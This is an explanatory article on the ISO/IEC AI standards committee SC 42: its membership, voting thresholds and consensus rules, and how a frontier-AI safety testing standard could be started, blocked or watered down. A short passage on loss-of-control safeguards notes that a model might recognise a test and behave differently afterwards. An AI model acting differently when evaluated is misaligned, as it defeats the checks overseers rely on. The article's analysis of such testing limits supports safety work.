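# The ISO/IEC AI Standards Committee (JTC 1/SC 42): Consensus Rules, Chinese Participation and Frontier AI Safety

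## What is SC 42, and what does it decide?

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) is the international committee that writes standards on artificial intelligence. National standards organisations from more than 50 countries, including China and the United States, take part as full members, and each country has one vote. The committee decides which AI standards to start, what goes into them and when a draft is ready to move on. It has no power over AI companies, and it does not test models, license them or certify anybody. Its documents matter only because auditors, buyers and legislators use them. Some people would like those documents to cover the safety of the most capable AI models. Since rival states take part in the committee, this raises the question of whether one of them could block or weaken such a standard.

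### The organisations and the people in them

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By agreement, IEC handles electrical and electronic engineering and ISO handles nearly everything else. Information technology concerns both, so they set up JTC 1 to handle it together. JTC 1 divides its work among subcommittees. It listed 19 of them at its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo, including ones for biometrics and brain-computer interfaces (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

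The members of ISO and IEC are organisations, one per country in each. ISO calls them member bodies and IEC calls them national committees; the neutral term is "national body". The US national body is ANSI, a private non-profit, and China's is SAC, which is part of the government. If a country has separate members in ISO and IEC and both want to join a joint committee, they send a single delegation.

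ISO and IEC set out the procedures in their rulebook, the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1. For years JTC 1 used a shared text plus several supplements. According to the schedule in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026), a single edition replaced them all on 5 October 2026. Any SC 42 ballot that closed before then followed the older texts.

Each national body chooses its own level of involvement. A P-member (participating) must vote on every question formally put to the committee and contribute to its meetings. An O-member (observing) receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings. Under the new edition of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), an abstention counts as taking part, but a P-member that misses a required ballot gets a reminder and becomes an O-member if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks. Any national body may join a subcommittee, whatever its status in the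 parent committee, so no country can keep another out. National bodies that are neither P-members nor O-members can still vote on the enquiry draft and the final draft, the two late versions of a standard.

SC 42's work is divided between delegates and experts, whom outsiders often confuse. Delegates speak for their countries at committee meetings, which usually take place twice a year. Only the head of a delegation, or someone the head has designated, may cast its vote. Experts do the drafting in working groups under the committee. A national body appoints them, but under the Directives they act "in a personal capacity" and do not officially represent that body. Each working group proceeds by consensus and sends its recommendations to the committee, where the countries decide.

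The personal-capacity rule doesn't guarantee that experts act independently. ISO/IEC recommend that experts stay in close contact with the national body that appointed them, and most have an employer who pays for their time. But the rule does mean that an engineer from Shenzhen or Seattle can accept a sentence in a working group without committing China or the United States to vote for it. Each country has one vote in the committee, however large its delegation, but it can appoint as many experts as it likes to a working group unless the committee has set a limit.

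A country forms its position in a mirror committee, a national group that follows one international committee and tells the national body how to vote. China's mirror committee for SC 42 is SAC/TC28/SC42. The Americans call theirs technical advisory groups, and ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025) names the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards as administrator of the one for JTC 1. Companies are not members of SC 42, but an AI developer can try to influence a standard by sending staff to the mirror committee, where they help shape the national vote, or by persuading the national body to appoint them as experts.

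Some international organisations can take part in a third way, called liaison. ISO's page for the committee lists the OECD, the European Commission, the World Trade Organization, the engineering association IEEE, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI, among others. These organisations can comment on drafts and appoint experts, but they cannot vote. Liaison is open only to non-profit and intergovernmental organisations, which again excludes the companies that build AI models.

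### How SC 42 began and what it works on

JTC 1 voted to create SC 42 at a plenary in Vladivostok in 2017 and appointed an American, Wael William Diab, as chair. ISO's and IEC's management boards took up the proposal that November, according to the committee's own history (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). SC 42 first met in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, where it resolved to include societal concerns in its programme of work in response to comments on the plan from ISO's board. The boards completed ratification in May. SC 42 also inherited JTC 1's older work on big data, which is one reason so much of its catalogue covers data quality.

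SC 42's official scope is "Standardization in the area of Artificial Intelligence". It is also meant to be the focus of JTC 1's AI programme and to guide other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. The word "safety" does not appear in the scope, but nothing there excludes it. SC 42 could take up a proposal on dangerous capabilities, just as it could one on image labelling, if enough members supported it.

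Five working groups do most of the committee's own drafting. They cover foundational standards (such as terminology and management systems), data, trustworthiness, use cases and applications, and computational approaches. SC 42 also runs joint working groups with other committees on AI testing, health informatics, functional safety, natural language processing, conformity assessment and financial services. Functional safety is an older engineering field concerned with whether the control and protection systems of a machine or plant work when something goes wrong. By September 2025 the joint groups outnumbered the ordinary ones, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) presents that as a sign of healthy collaboration. It also gives other committees, with their own members, a say in much of the work. Proposals on the most capable models would probably go to the trustworthiness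 or testing groups. Only the computational approaches group mentions anything of the kind in its published roadmap, which lists a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI being artificial general intelligence) five or more years ahead.

The committee has grown a good deal since December 2020, when ISO counted 31 P-members, 16 O-members, 6 published standards and 22 in development. In September 2025, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reported 49 P-members, 40 publications and 61 active projects. By April 2026, ISO's page for SC 42 showed 55 P-members, 26 O-members, 41 published standards and 50 in development. The drop from 61 to 50 may come from different ways of counting projects rather than from cancelled work. The business plan also mentions more than 800 individual experts and about 250 people at a typical plenary, half of them online. About a third of the member countries are developing nations. A state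 that hopes to steer the committee now has one vote among 55 rather than one among 31, so its vote carries less weight.

Most plenary decisions are undramatic. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions from the October 2024 meeting in Versailles, under a heading that describes them as unanimous unless marked otherwise. The first supported a joint group with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. In Berlin in April 2023, the members agreed to ballot five proposals for new documents, including guidance on human oversight of AI systems and requirements for functional safety. Plenaries also set up and disband groups, approve liaisons and appoint the convenors who lead the working groups. The committee exerts much of its influence through these early choices, since a subject that nobody proposes never reaches a vote on text.

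Other organisations also develop AI standards. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the summer issue of USNC Current, a newsletter from the US national committee of the IEC, three HP employees call SC 42 the primary international venue for AI standardisation. They also describe faster-moving work on AI agents at IEEE, the internet standards bodies and open-source foundations. At the time, SC 42 had not yet opened a separate project on agents.

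### The kinds of document

SC 42's publications carry different weight. An International Standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, ranks highest and needs the broadest agreement among countries. A technical specification, such as ISO/IEC TS 12791 on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, may also contain requirements, but it is meant for subjects that are still developing or texts that cannot yet win the support an International Standard needs. A technical report, such as ISO/IEC TR 20226 on the environmental footprint of AI systems, only provides information and cannot contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. A publicly available specification is quicker to produce and is meant for urgent market needs. It lapses after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another type of document.

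The force of a sentence in a document depends on its verb. The 2021 edition of Part 2 of the Directives, a separate rulebook on drafting, reserves "shall" for requirements, the criteria that a user must meet without deviation to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course of action that the committee thinks particularly suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission, as ISO explains in a short guide for drafters.

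A company that skips a pre-release test cannot claim to follow a standard that says "the developer shall test the model for this capability", but it can if the standard says "should" instead of "shall". The title on the cover doesn't show whether a document sets requirements. ISO/IEC 42005, on assessing the impact of AI systems, is a full International Standard, but its purpose is to give guidance. Anyone who wants to weaken a text can therefore do so less visibly than by voting it down, either by changing the verbs or by moving the material into a technical report.

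### Why voluntary standards carry weight

ISO and IEC standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding by referring to them.

Certification is the most direct commercial route. An organisation can pay an auditor to check its procedures against ISO/IEC 42001 and then show the certificate to customers. In July 2025 SC 42 published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, on the competence and rigour required of certifying bodies. A ministry or a bank can require a certificate in a tender, which makes the standard effectively mandatory for bidders. The certificate covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and risk reviews for managing AI, so a company could hold one even if nobody has tested its models for dangerous abilities.

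Legislators use standards to avoid writing technical detail themselves. Colorado's AI law, as first signed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the frameworks a company could model its risk programme on. In the European Union, a company that follows the harmonised standards for the AI Act is presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. A European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, is responsible for writing these standards, and it shares some projects with SC 42, including a planned joint ballot on functional safety. National bodies may also adopt an ISO or IEC text as a national standard, so wording agreed in SC 42 can appear in the standards of dozens of countries.

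Trade law also pushes governments to use international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a member that writes a technical regulation must base it on the relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. A regulation that follows the standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. ISO and IEC cite this status at the front of their Directives, along with six WTO principles for judging whether a standard counts as international, including openness, impartiality and consensus. A committee that shut out China, or any other large economy, would weaken its claim to that status. However, the agreement deals with goods, so it is less clear whether it applies to AI sold as an online service.

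### What a frontier safety standard would have to contain

Frontier AI safety means work to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It includes tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds for unacceptable risk and safeguards against loss of control. AI standards on data quality or bias may help with some of this, but they have other purposes.

The ISO/IEC drafting rules make frontier AI safety hard to standardize. They allow only objectively verifiable requirements and ban phrases like "sufficiently strong". A standard may not specify a product's reliability if no known test can confirm it in a reasonably short time. For complicated products, a standard can often require the supplier to publish performance data instead, but the rules don't allow this for health and safety requirements. Where no good test exists yet, the likely result is a technical specification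 or a report, so a frontier safety text could end up weak even if no country opposed it.

A standard for testing dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, would have to specify the tasks, whether novices or trained biologists attempt them with and without the model, and the scoring method. It would also have to specify how hard testers must try to elicit the capability, including how many attempts they make, which tools they use, and whether they test a version of the model without its trained refusals. Otherwise, a developer could pass because its testers made too little effort to find the capability.

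A standard that set a **risk threshold** would name a test result and its consequence. For example, if novices with the model complete more than a given share of the steps, the developer shall not release it until specified safeguards have passed a specified test. An auditor can check whether a score exceeds a number, but choosing the number is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and countries can disagree about that in good faith.

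To guard against loss of control, a standard could require that a named operator can halt every running copy of a model within a set time, and that a model under test cannot reach outside networks. An inspector could verify both. It is much harder to write a requirement that the model will not work against people trying to stop it. A short test is weak evidence of this if the model can recognise the test and behave differently afterwards, and rewording the requirement would not solve that problem.

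## How does a proposal become a standard, and how many countries can stop it?

If all 55 of SC 42's P-members vote and nobody else does, 19 of them can stop the committee from starting a new standard, and 14 can stop a finished draft. Fewer are enough when some members abstain. China has one of these votes, so it can't stop or pass a standard alone.

Suppose a country wants SC 42 to write a standard for dangerous-capability testing. The proposal would go through up to six stages before publication. Countries vote at some stages and only comment at others, and the votes have different thresholds for approval.

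### Starting the project

The work could begin as a preliminary work item, an optional stage for subjects that are not ready for a full project. The committee opens the item and assigns it to a group of experts, who prepare an outline or first draft. This stage might suit testing for dangerous capabilities, since the methods are still changing. Under the 2026 Directives, ISO/IEC cancel any preliminary item that has not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

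SC 42's work on the reliability of AI systems began as a preliminary item, which the members opened in April 2024 with an Indian editor, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024). In May, British and Chinese experts suggested a new title, "Reliability Assessment of AI Systems", and the working group agreed, according to minutes of India's mirror committee from the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024). In October the committee voted to put the proposal to a ballot as a technical specification. The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia objected, although British experts had helped to name the project.

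The formal proposal is called a new work item proposal (NP). Any national body can submit one, as can the committee's secretariat, another committee, the chief executive of ISO or IEC, and the technical management boards, which oversee technical work in the two organisations. Organisations with category A liaison, the fullest form, can also submit proposals. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 approved a category A liaison with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, so a proposal on testing could come from outside the national bodies. An AI company can't submit a proposal in its own name.

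The proposer fills in a form that justifies the project, nominates a leader and suggests a working group. The proposer also attaches a draft or at least an outline. The form must explain how the project fits the committee's business plan, or why it doesn't. A poor fit is no obstacle to approval, according to ISO's *TMB Communiqué No. 83* (2026), which reports decisions of ISO's technical management board. The chair and secretariat then check the form, compare the proposal with existing work and may add recommendations.

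A testing proposal could meet opposition if it overlaps with existing work. In April 2024 SC 42 considered a proposal from SC 7, JTC 1's subcommittee on software engineering, for a standard on testing machine-learning systems. SC 42 said it would prefer the project not to go ahead, because it overlapped with a specification already in development. SC 42 has since started its own series on testing AI. A country that disliked a dangerous-capability standard could argue that this series already covered the subject, without arguing against safety.

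Once the form is ready, the P-members vote by correspondence. The ballot lasts 12 weeks, or 8 if the chair shortens it after consulting the proposer, the committee manager and the head office. O-members receive the proposal for information only. To pass, the proposal needs a yes from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five of those voting yes must nominate experts to work on it. If the proposal wins the vote but attracts too few experts, the proposer can ask for a second ballot, lasting four weeks, to find more.

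The second condition may matter for frontier AI, since few countries have companies or institutes that test the most capable models. But a committee can ask the technical management board to accept fewer than five nominations if it can document that only a very small number of P-members have the necessary knowledge. Experts without direct experience can also take part, so five nominations would not guarantee a competent group.

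ISO/IEC's *Report of voting* (2025), from an NP ballot in JTC 1's programming-languages subcommittee, shows how the secretariat collects countries' responses. Each country has a row, with columns for yes, no, abstention, comments, and whether it will take part by naming experts.

A P-member that votes no on an NP has to justify its decision, or the secretariat will not count its vote. The secretariat is not allowed to judge the quality of the justification, so a country that has decided to vote no can easily meet this requirement. In May 2024, for example, India's mirror committee decided to reject a proposal on making model training more efficient and asked three of its members to write the comments.

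### Drafting and comment

An approved project goes to a working group, where the project leader and the nominated experts write a working draft. If they agree that the document needs a wider scope or significant technical changes, two-thirds of the P-members voting must confirm this. The rule would make it hard to turn a standard on dangerous capabilities into one on another subject, but replacing "shall" with "should" in a few places might not count as a significant technical change.

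The next version, the committee draft (CD), goes to all P-members and O-members, who have 8 to 16 weeks to comment but do not vote. ISO/IEC call this the principal stage for taking national comments into account, and the committee has to respond to every comment. The secretariat then proposes the next step, such as discussing the draft at a meeting or sending it to the enquiry stage. If at least two P-members disagree with a plan to move on without a meeting, the committee has to hold one.

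Drafts keep circulating until the chair judges that the P-members have reached consensus, or until the committee drops or defers the project. If consensus is in doubt, a two-thirds vote may be enough. The chair can also skip the CD, normally after the working group's leaders confirm that the experts agree. ISO/IEC advise against skipping it if that could damage consensus or the document's quality, which seems likely for a contested text on frontier models.

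### The enquiry and approval votes

The enquiry draft (DIS) goes to every national body in ISO and IEC for a 12-week vote, including those that are not members of SC 42. It has to pass two tests:

- At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all the votes cast, by P-members and everybody else, may be negative.

Both counts exclude abstentions and votes against that come without technical comments. If a country's comments are not clearly technical, the committee manager must contact the country within two weeks, and any dispute they can't settle goes to the technical management board. A country therefore couldn't block the testing standard just by calling it politically unwelcome. It could, however, raise the technical objection that different laboratories get different results from the same test, which may well be true.

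Some countries vote no at this stage to get the draft changed. National bodies cannot make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text, so a country that finds part of a draft unacceptable has to vote no and explain why. The committee must try to resolve these objections, and the same country may vote yes on the next version.

A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. If it needs technical changes, the chair can send it to a final vote or put a revised DIS to one more ballot of eight weeks. The final draft (FDIS) goes to all national bodies for a six-week vote and must pass the same two tests. Nobody can change its technical content at this point.

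ISO/IEC's *Result of voting* (2024) shows how the two tests work together in an FDIS ballot in the programming-languages subcommittee. In the first test, all 15 P-members that voted were in favour. The second test also counted a vote from one country that was not a P-member, and none of the 16 voters voted against. The count leaves out P-members that abstained.

The ballots and comment periods total 38 weeks if the committee uses every stage at its default length, or 20 weeks if it uses the shortest new proposal (NP) ballot and skips the committee draft (CD) and final draft (FDIS) stages. Drafting takes up most of the remaining time. ISO or IEC automatically cancels a project that does not reach the enquiry stage within 30 months or the approval stage within 36. The committee can request one extension of up to 12 months for an International Standard.

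These limits are tight, judging by SC 42's record. The committee's project on human oversight of AI systems was approved in August 2023, and its enquiry vote was planned for February 2025. The 12-week vote on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), began on 24 November 2025, about 27 months after approval. A dangerous-capability standard that moved at that speed would reach the enquiry stage with three months to spare, so an opponent who could not win a vote might still gain from delay.

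Time that laboratories spend trying out a test together does not count towards the limit, which would particularly help a testing standard. If several laboratories ran the same biological or cybersecurity tests to see whether their results agreed, the committee could pause the project until they had finished.

### How many refusals it takes

An NP fails when more than a third of the P-members voting refuse it, so 19 refusals out of 55 votes are enough. A DIS fails when more than a quarter of all votes are negative, which takes 14 out of 55. The table gives the smallest number of valid refusals that would stop each type of document, including technical specifications and reports, which have their own rules.

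| Who votes | NP or technical specification | DIS or FDIS | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 P-members | 19 | 14 | 28 |
| 40 P-members (15 abstain) | 14 | 11 | 20 |
| 35 P-members (20 abstain) | 12 | 9 | 18 |
| All 55 P-members, and 15 other national bodies that vote yes where they can | 19 | 18 | 28 |

Abstentions make a DIS easier to block. When 20 P-members abstain, the number of negative votes needed to stop it falls from 14 to 9. A country that abstains because it has no view therefore helps the opponents, whether it means to or not. ISO/IEC nevertheless encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input or national agreement.

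Votes from outside the committee can raise or lower the number of P-members needed to block a standard. With 15 extra votes in favour, the total is 70, a quarter of that is 17.5, and opponents need 18 refusals. More outside support could raise this to 19 but no further, because a proposal refused by 19 of the 55 P-members fails the first test. If ten outside national bodies voted no, the total would be 65 and 17 refusals would be more than a quarter, so only seven P-members would have to join them.

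If every P-member voted and nobody else did, China would therefore need 18 allies to stop the testing proposal at the start, or 13 to stop the DIS. With 20 abstentions, it would need 11 allies to stop the proposal or 8 to stop the DIS. To pass a text of its own with all 55 members voting, China would need 37 votes in favour for an NP and 42 for a DIS, including its own. The same thresholds apply to the United States.

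But the rules set no minimum number of votes on an NP. If 48 P-members abstained, five voted yes and named experts, and two voted no, the proposal would pass with 71 per cent. Any five countries could start a project that way, including China and four partners. In June 2026, ISO considered a quorum for these ballots and decided against it. The technical management board reasoned that a quorum could distort the role of abstention, which lets members without expertise or an agreed national position take part openly. This is a fair point, but without a quorum, a country that wants its doubts about a proposal to count should vote no.

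### What happens when a standard fails

If a DIS fails, the chair can put a revised version to a new eight-week vote, send the text back for comments or turn it into a draft technical specification. The committee can also cancel the project. A failed FDIS goes back to the committee, which has much the same choices.

The technical specification is the most useful of these for supporters of a contested text. It needs an eight-week ballot and approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting, but there is no separate limit on negative votes, and countries outside the committee don't vote. If 41 P-members vote yes on a DIS and 14 vote no, it fails because 14 is more than a quarter of the 55 votes. The same votes would approve a technical specification, because 74.5 per cent in favour is more than two-thirds.

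A coalition of 14 to 18 P-members could thus keep dangerous-capability tests out of an International Standard but not out of a technical specification. The specification could contain the same requirements, word for word, but it would have a lower status, and turning it into a standard later would again need approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting.

A technical report is even harder to stop. A simple majority of the P-members voting can start one without an NP, and a simple majority can approve it in an eight-week ballot. If every P-member voted, opponents would need 28 votes against it. But a report can't contain requirements, so supporters of the testing standard would gain little from one. A publicly available specification also needs only a simple majority and can contain requirements, but it is temporary. It would be an attractive first step for a majority that can't reach two-thirds.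 SC 42 would have to choose it early, because under the 2026 rules a committee can no longer convert a standard into a publicly available specification after a failed enquiry or approval ballot.

Proposers can also choose a technical specification instead of a standard from the start. At its October 2024 plenary, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 agreed to ballot six proposals, three of which were for technical specifications. An NP for a specification needs the same two-thirds majority as an NP for a standard, so the first vote is no easier, but a specification avoids the quarter test later.

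### How SC 42's members have voted

The closest real case to the imagined proposal is ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, an NP from the trustworthiness working group. SC 42 first held an internal ballot on whether to launch the NP. The ballot was due to close on 19 September 2024, according to a list from the Bureau of Indian Standards. *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (Filip, 2024) gives the result as 23 in favour, 6 against and 11 abstentions, or 79.3 per cent support excluding abstentions.

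The margin was smaller than it looks. If this vote had been the NP ballot itself, ten no votes out of 29 would have stopped the proposal, so four countries would have had to switch from yes to no. If the same members had split the same way on a DIS, with nobody else voting, eight no votes would have been enough, so only two countries would have had to switch. Filip's report does not name the countries on either side, so it offers no evidence that China was among the six that voted no. The proposal was also only for guidance, and a standard with requirements for AI developers might have met more resistance.

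Filip also reports that the technical specification for treating unwanted bias, ISO/IEC TS 12791, passed its second ballot with 28 in favour, 1 against and 11 abstentions. SC 42 had agreed to a longer schedule to make room for this ballot, and had evidently dealt with most objections by the time of the vote.

Both ballots drew 40 responses. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Chair Summary of Plenary Outcomes* (2024) reports 37 P-members in October 2023, so it seems that nearly every member responded and more than a quarter of them abstained. At that rate, about 15 of 55 members would abstain. As the table shows, 14 refusals would then stop an NP and 11 would stop a DIS. These are probably better estimates than 19 and 14, though they rest on only two ballots from 2024.

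Workload may explain some of the abstentions. In May 2024 India's mirror committee had 11 SC 42 documents to consider, with closing dates between late May and mid-August. They included six new proposals, an enquiry draft and three final drafts. India has a large national committee with its own working groups, but a country with only a few AI experts would find it hard to form a view on every text.

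The plenary resolutions are more informative about who objects because they name the countries. At the October 2024 meeting, the United Kingdom and the United States each objected to launching four of the six NP ballots. Australia and Germany joined them in objecting to a proposal on the quality of generative AI output, which had an Indian editor, and four countries abstained. Only the United Kingdom and the United States objected to a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models, which had a Chinese editor, but seven countries abstained. All six proposals still went to a ballot. China did not object to or abstain from any of the resolutions at that meeting.

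A member can agree to hold a ballot on a proposal and then vote against it, so China's silence at the plenary doesn't show how it voted afterwards. But the countries that most often tried publicly to stop new work were Western, and there were too few of them to succeed. The resolutions don't record the reasons for their objections, which may have been about quality, duplication or timing.

A failed NP can be put to a vote again. In April 2024 SC 42 agreed, over an objection from the United States, to hold a second ballot on a proposal for guidance on lightweight AI systems, so the first ballot must have failed. The second must have succeeded, because by October the committee was refining the project's scope. Blocking a dangerous-capability standard once would therefore not keep it off the agenda if its supporters were willing to revise it and try again.

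### What the 2026 rules changed

A single edition of the ISO/IEC Directives replaced the *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023* (ISO/IEC, 2023) and the other older texts. It still requires large majorities and gives each country one vote, but it makes parts of the process faster and gives the chair more discretion. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) lists the main changes for committees.

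The chair can now shorten the ballot on a new proposal (NP) to eight weeks without a committee resolution, and can skip the committee draft (CD) stage without a committee decision. The vote on a final draft (FDIS) now lasts six weeks. SC 42's members had eight, from 19 February to 16 April 2025, to vote on ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). A national mirror committee that meets only every two months or so could miss its chance to discuss a final draft.

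The deadlines changed as well. Committees used to choose between development schedules of different lengths, and SC 42 often moved its projects to slower ones. At its two plenaries in 2024, it switched seven projects to 36 months. One of them, on AI systems that nudge people's behaviour, had started with 18 months. Every project now has 36 months, so a committee that falls behind can no longer switch schedules. The single extension applies only to International Standards and their amendments, not to specifications or reports.

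A new adoption process replaces two older shortcuts, the fast track and JTC 1's procedure for turning outside specifications into international standards. Committees can use the new process for an existing document that fits their scope and fills a recognised gap. If another organisation published a good method for testing dangerous capabilities, SC 42 might be able to adopt that text instead of writing its own from scratch.

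For a testing standard, the most important change could be the one to joint voting. SC 42 shares its working group on AI testing with SC 7. Previously, only P-members of the committee that administered a joint group counted as P-members in the enquiry and final votes. In June 2026 ISO decided that P-members of all participating committees should count. They must all vote, and a country that belongs to more than one committee still has a single vote.

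If SC 7 brought in five countries that were not P-members of SC 42, the combined membership would be 60, and it would take 16 refusals to stop a DIS instead of 14, assuming everyone voted. But members that know more about software than about AI might abstain, which would lower the number of refusals needed. Supporters and opponents of the testing standard would have to look for votes in SC 7 as well as in SC 42. ISO's decision concerns groups shared between ISO committees, so it may not cover the functional safety group, which SC 42 shares with an IEC committee.

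## What counts as consensus, and what can an objector do without the votes?

A minority in SC 42 can't stop a standard just by objecting, but it can delay the project, and ISO or IEC cancel projects that run out of time. It can also offer to drop its objections in return for a weaker text. How well either tactic works depends on what counts as consensus, because a draft normally reaches the enquiry vote (DIS) only when the chair judges that the P-members agree on it.

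### The definition, phrase by phrase

ISO/IEC define consensus in clause 2.5.7 of their Directives as "general agreement", which need not be unanimous. They set no percentage for it, and a two-thirds vote is only a fallback for a chair who has doubts about a revised draft.

General agreement requires that there is no "sustained opposition". An objection is sustained if somebody has expressed it at a minuted meeting, an important part of the concerned interests maintains it, and it is incompatible with the committee's consensus. ANSI's *Building consensus in the virtual environment* (2020), a set of training slides, gives American participants the same test. A country that only sends written comments, or objects once and then goes quiet, doesn't seem to meet this test, so an objector has to attend meetings, get its view into the minutes and keep repeating it.

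The opposition must also concern "substantial issues", a term ISO/IEC don't define. In a standard for dangerous-capability testing, a ban on releasing a model that fails a test is plainly a substantial issue, and the order of the annexes is not. The number of attempts that testers make at each task is a harder case, because it looks like a detail but could decide whether a model passes.

The vaguest phrase is "any important part of the concerned interests". The committee's leaders decide case by case whose interests these are, and they don't have to go by the number of countries. For a testing standard, the interests might include AI developers, testing laboratories, regulators and consumer groups. China and the United States have one vote each, but a chair could reasonably treat either as an important part of the interests in a standard on frontier models, because so many of the developers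 are in those two countries. Ten countries without such developers would have ten votes in a ballot but might matter less at this stage.

The rest of the definition concerns how the committee reaches agreement: it must try to consider everyone's views and to settle arguments that conflict. The committee only has to try, so it meets this requirement if it has listened, replied and looked for a compromise, even if someone is still unhappy.

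The internet-standards engineer Mark Nottingham points out that the EU's regulation on standardisation defines consensus in almost the same words as ISO and IEC, and that US government policy also asks for general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. Neither prescribes a particular process for reaching consensus. A text that SC 42 approved over a recorded objection could therefore still count as a consensus standard under EU and US rules.

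### Who judges, and why there is no veto

The chair decides whether there is consensus after consulting the committee manager and, if necessary, the project leader. When a member declares sustained opposition, ISO/IEC recommend that these leaders first check whether it comes from an important part of the interests concerned. If not, they record the objection and carry on. If so, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they don't have to succeed, and sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto".

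If objectors had a veto, any one of the 55 P-members could stop a draft, and the voting thresholds at the later stages would hardly matter. But the rule against a veto is hard to reconcile with other parts of the Directives. Their definition of consensus rules out sustained opposition, and their general principles say consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections". An objector would quote those passages against a chair who cited the veto rule to move on. The Directives seem to let leaders proceed when they can't satisfy the objector without upsetting agreement on everything else.

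Suppose China and three other countries oppose a requirement that outside testers get access to a model before its release. They say so at two meetings and the minutes record it. The chair might decide that four countries, one of them home to several leading developers, are an important part of the concerned interests, and ask the working group to look for other wording. If the group finds none that the remaining members can accept, the chair can send the draft to the enquiry vote with the requirement still in it. From then on, the test of sustained opposition no longer applies, and the four countries can stop the draft only with enough votes.

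### What a determined minority can do

The table lists the main options. Some of the times are periods fixed in the Directives, and the others are estimates.

| Tactic | Clause | Who can do it | Likely cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold agreement in a working group | 1.12.1, 2.4.5 | One expert, if the convenor gives way | 4 to 6 weeks for each extra meeting |
| Refuse to decide on late documents | 5.4 | One expert or P-member at the meeting | Until the next meeting |
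| Object to a question circulated for consent | 1.7.6 | One P-member | Until a ballot or meeting settles it |
| Send a large number of comments | 2.5.4, 2.6.5 | One national body | Weeks or months |
| Force a draft back to a meeting | 2.5.4, 2.6.5 | Two P-members | Up to about 14 weeks |
| Narrow the scope | 1.7.5, 2.4.3 | Probably a simple majority | One committee decision |
| Change "shall" to "should" | 2.5.4 | Anyone who can persuade the working group | None; it may save time |
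| Settle for a technical specification | 2.5.10, 2.6.4, 2.7.7 | Supporters and objectors together | An 8-week ballot |
| Appeal | 6 | One P-member | None before the final vote, then perhaps a year |

Working groups decide by consensus and don't vote, so if an expert keeps disagreeing, the convenor has to judge whether the group has reached consensus. ISO's starter guide for convenors tells them to steer people towards consensus while treating all views equally, so a patient objector will usually get a hearing. It would also be hard to rule an expert out of order for having an interest at stake, because ISO accepts in its June 2026 communiqué that experts have interests to protect, and sees no conflict of interest in representing them as long as this is done in the spirit of consensus-building.

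A new working group meeting requires six weeks' notice if it is face-to-face and four if it is virtual, but follow-up meetings on the same agenda are exempt. A convenor who expects an objection can therefore schedule weekly follow-ups to wear down the objector.

An objector can delay a decision, but not change its outcome, by withholding consent on several procedural matters. Papers must go out six weeks before a committee meeting, or three weeks before a working group meeting. If they are late, the meeting can act on them only if everyone entitled to decide agrees, so a single refusal postpones the matter. A committee meeting can run past its planned finishing time only if every P-member present consents. Otherwise, the members must confirm any decisions made after that time by correspondence. The chair can also circulate an uncontroversial question for four weeks and treat silence as approval,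 but one objection sends it to a vote.

The committee has to respond to every comment on a draft, and a country may send as many as it likes. Settling 1,000 comments at four minutes each would take a working group about 67 hours of meetings. An editor can shorten this by grouping duplicates and proposing answers in advance. ISO's online drafting platform should also help, since experts can now raise problems while the text is being written, and ISO plans to add a table for sorting and filtering comments.

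A committee can also answer a comment by rejecting it. One Indian commenter wanted the definition of an AI impact assessment to include effects on organisations. The reply, in a table from the Bureau of Indian Standards, accepts the reasoning but notes that SC 42 had already rejected similar comments on ISO/IEC 42005. It suggests raising the point again at the international level. A committee may therefore have to consider a rejected comment again when it works on another document.

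**The two-member rule.** After the comment period on a committee draft (CD), the secretariat has up to four weeks to propose the next step. If it proposes to proceed without a meeting, two P-members can require one by asking within eight weeks. If they wait until the last day and the working group then calls a face-to-face meeting, 14 weeks will have passed. The secretariat can avoid this delay by proposing a meeting itself.

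The two countries can't dictate what happens at the meeting. The committee has to produce another draft only if the chair judges that the meeting ended without agreement. Two P-members can also force a meeting after an enquiry vote if they disagree with the chair's decision on how to proceed.

**Narrowing the scope.** ISO/IEC set no special majority for narrowing a project's scope, so the usual simple majority probably applies. The project's supporters could argue, however, that a drastic cut is a "significant technical change" and needs two-thirds. Opponents of the testing standard might propose that it cover only how developers report their tests, not which tests they must run. If the committee accepted this, restoring the original scope would take two-thirds of the votes.

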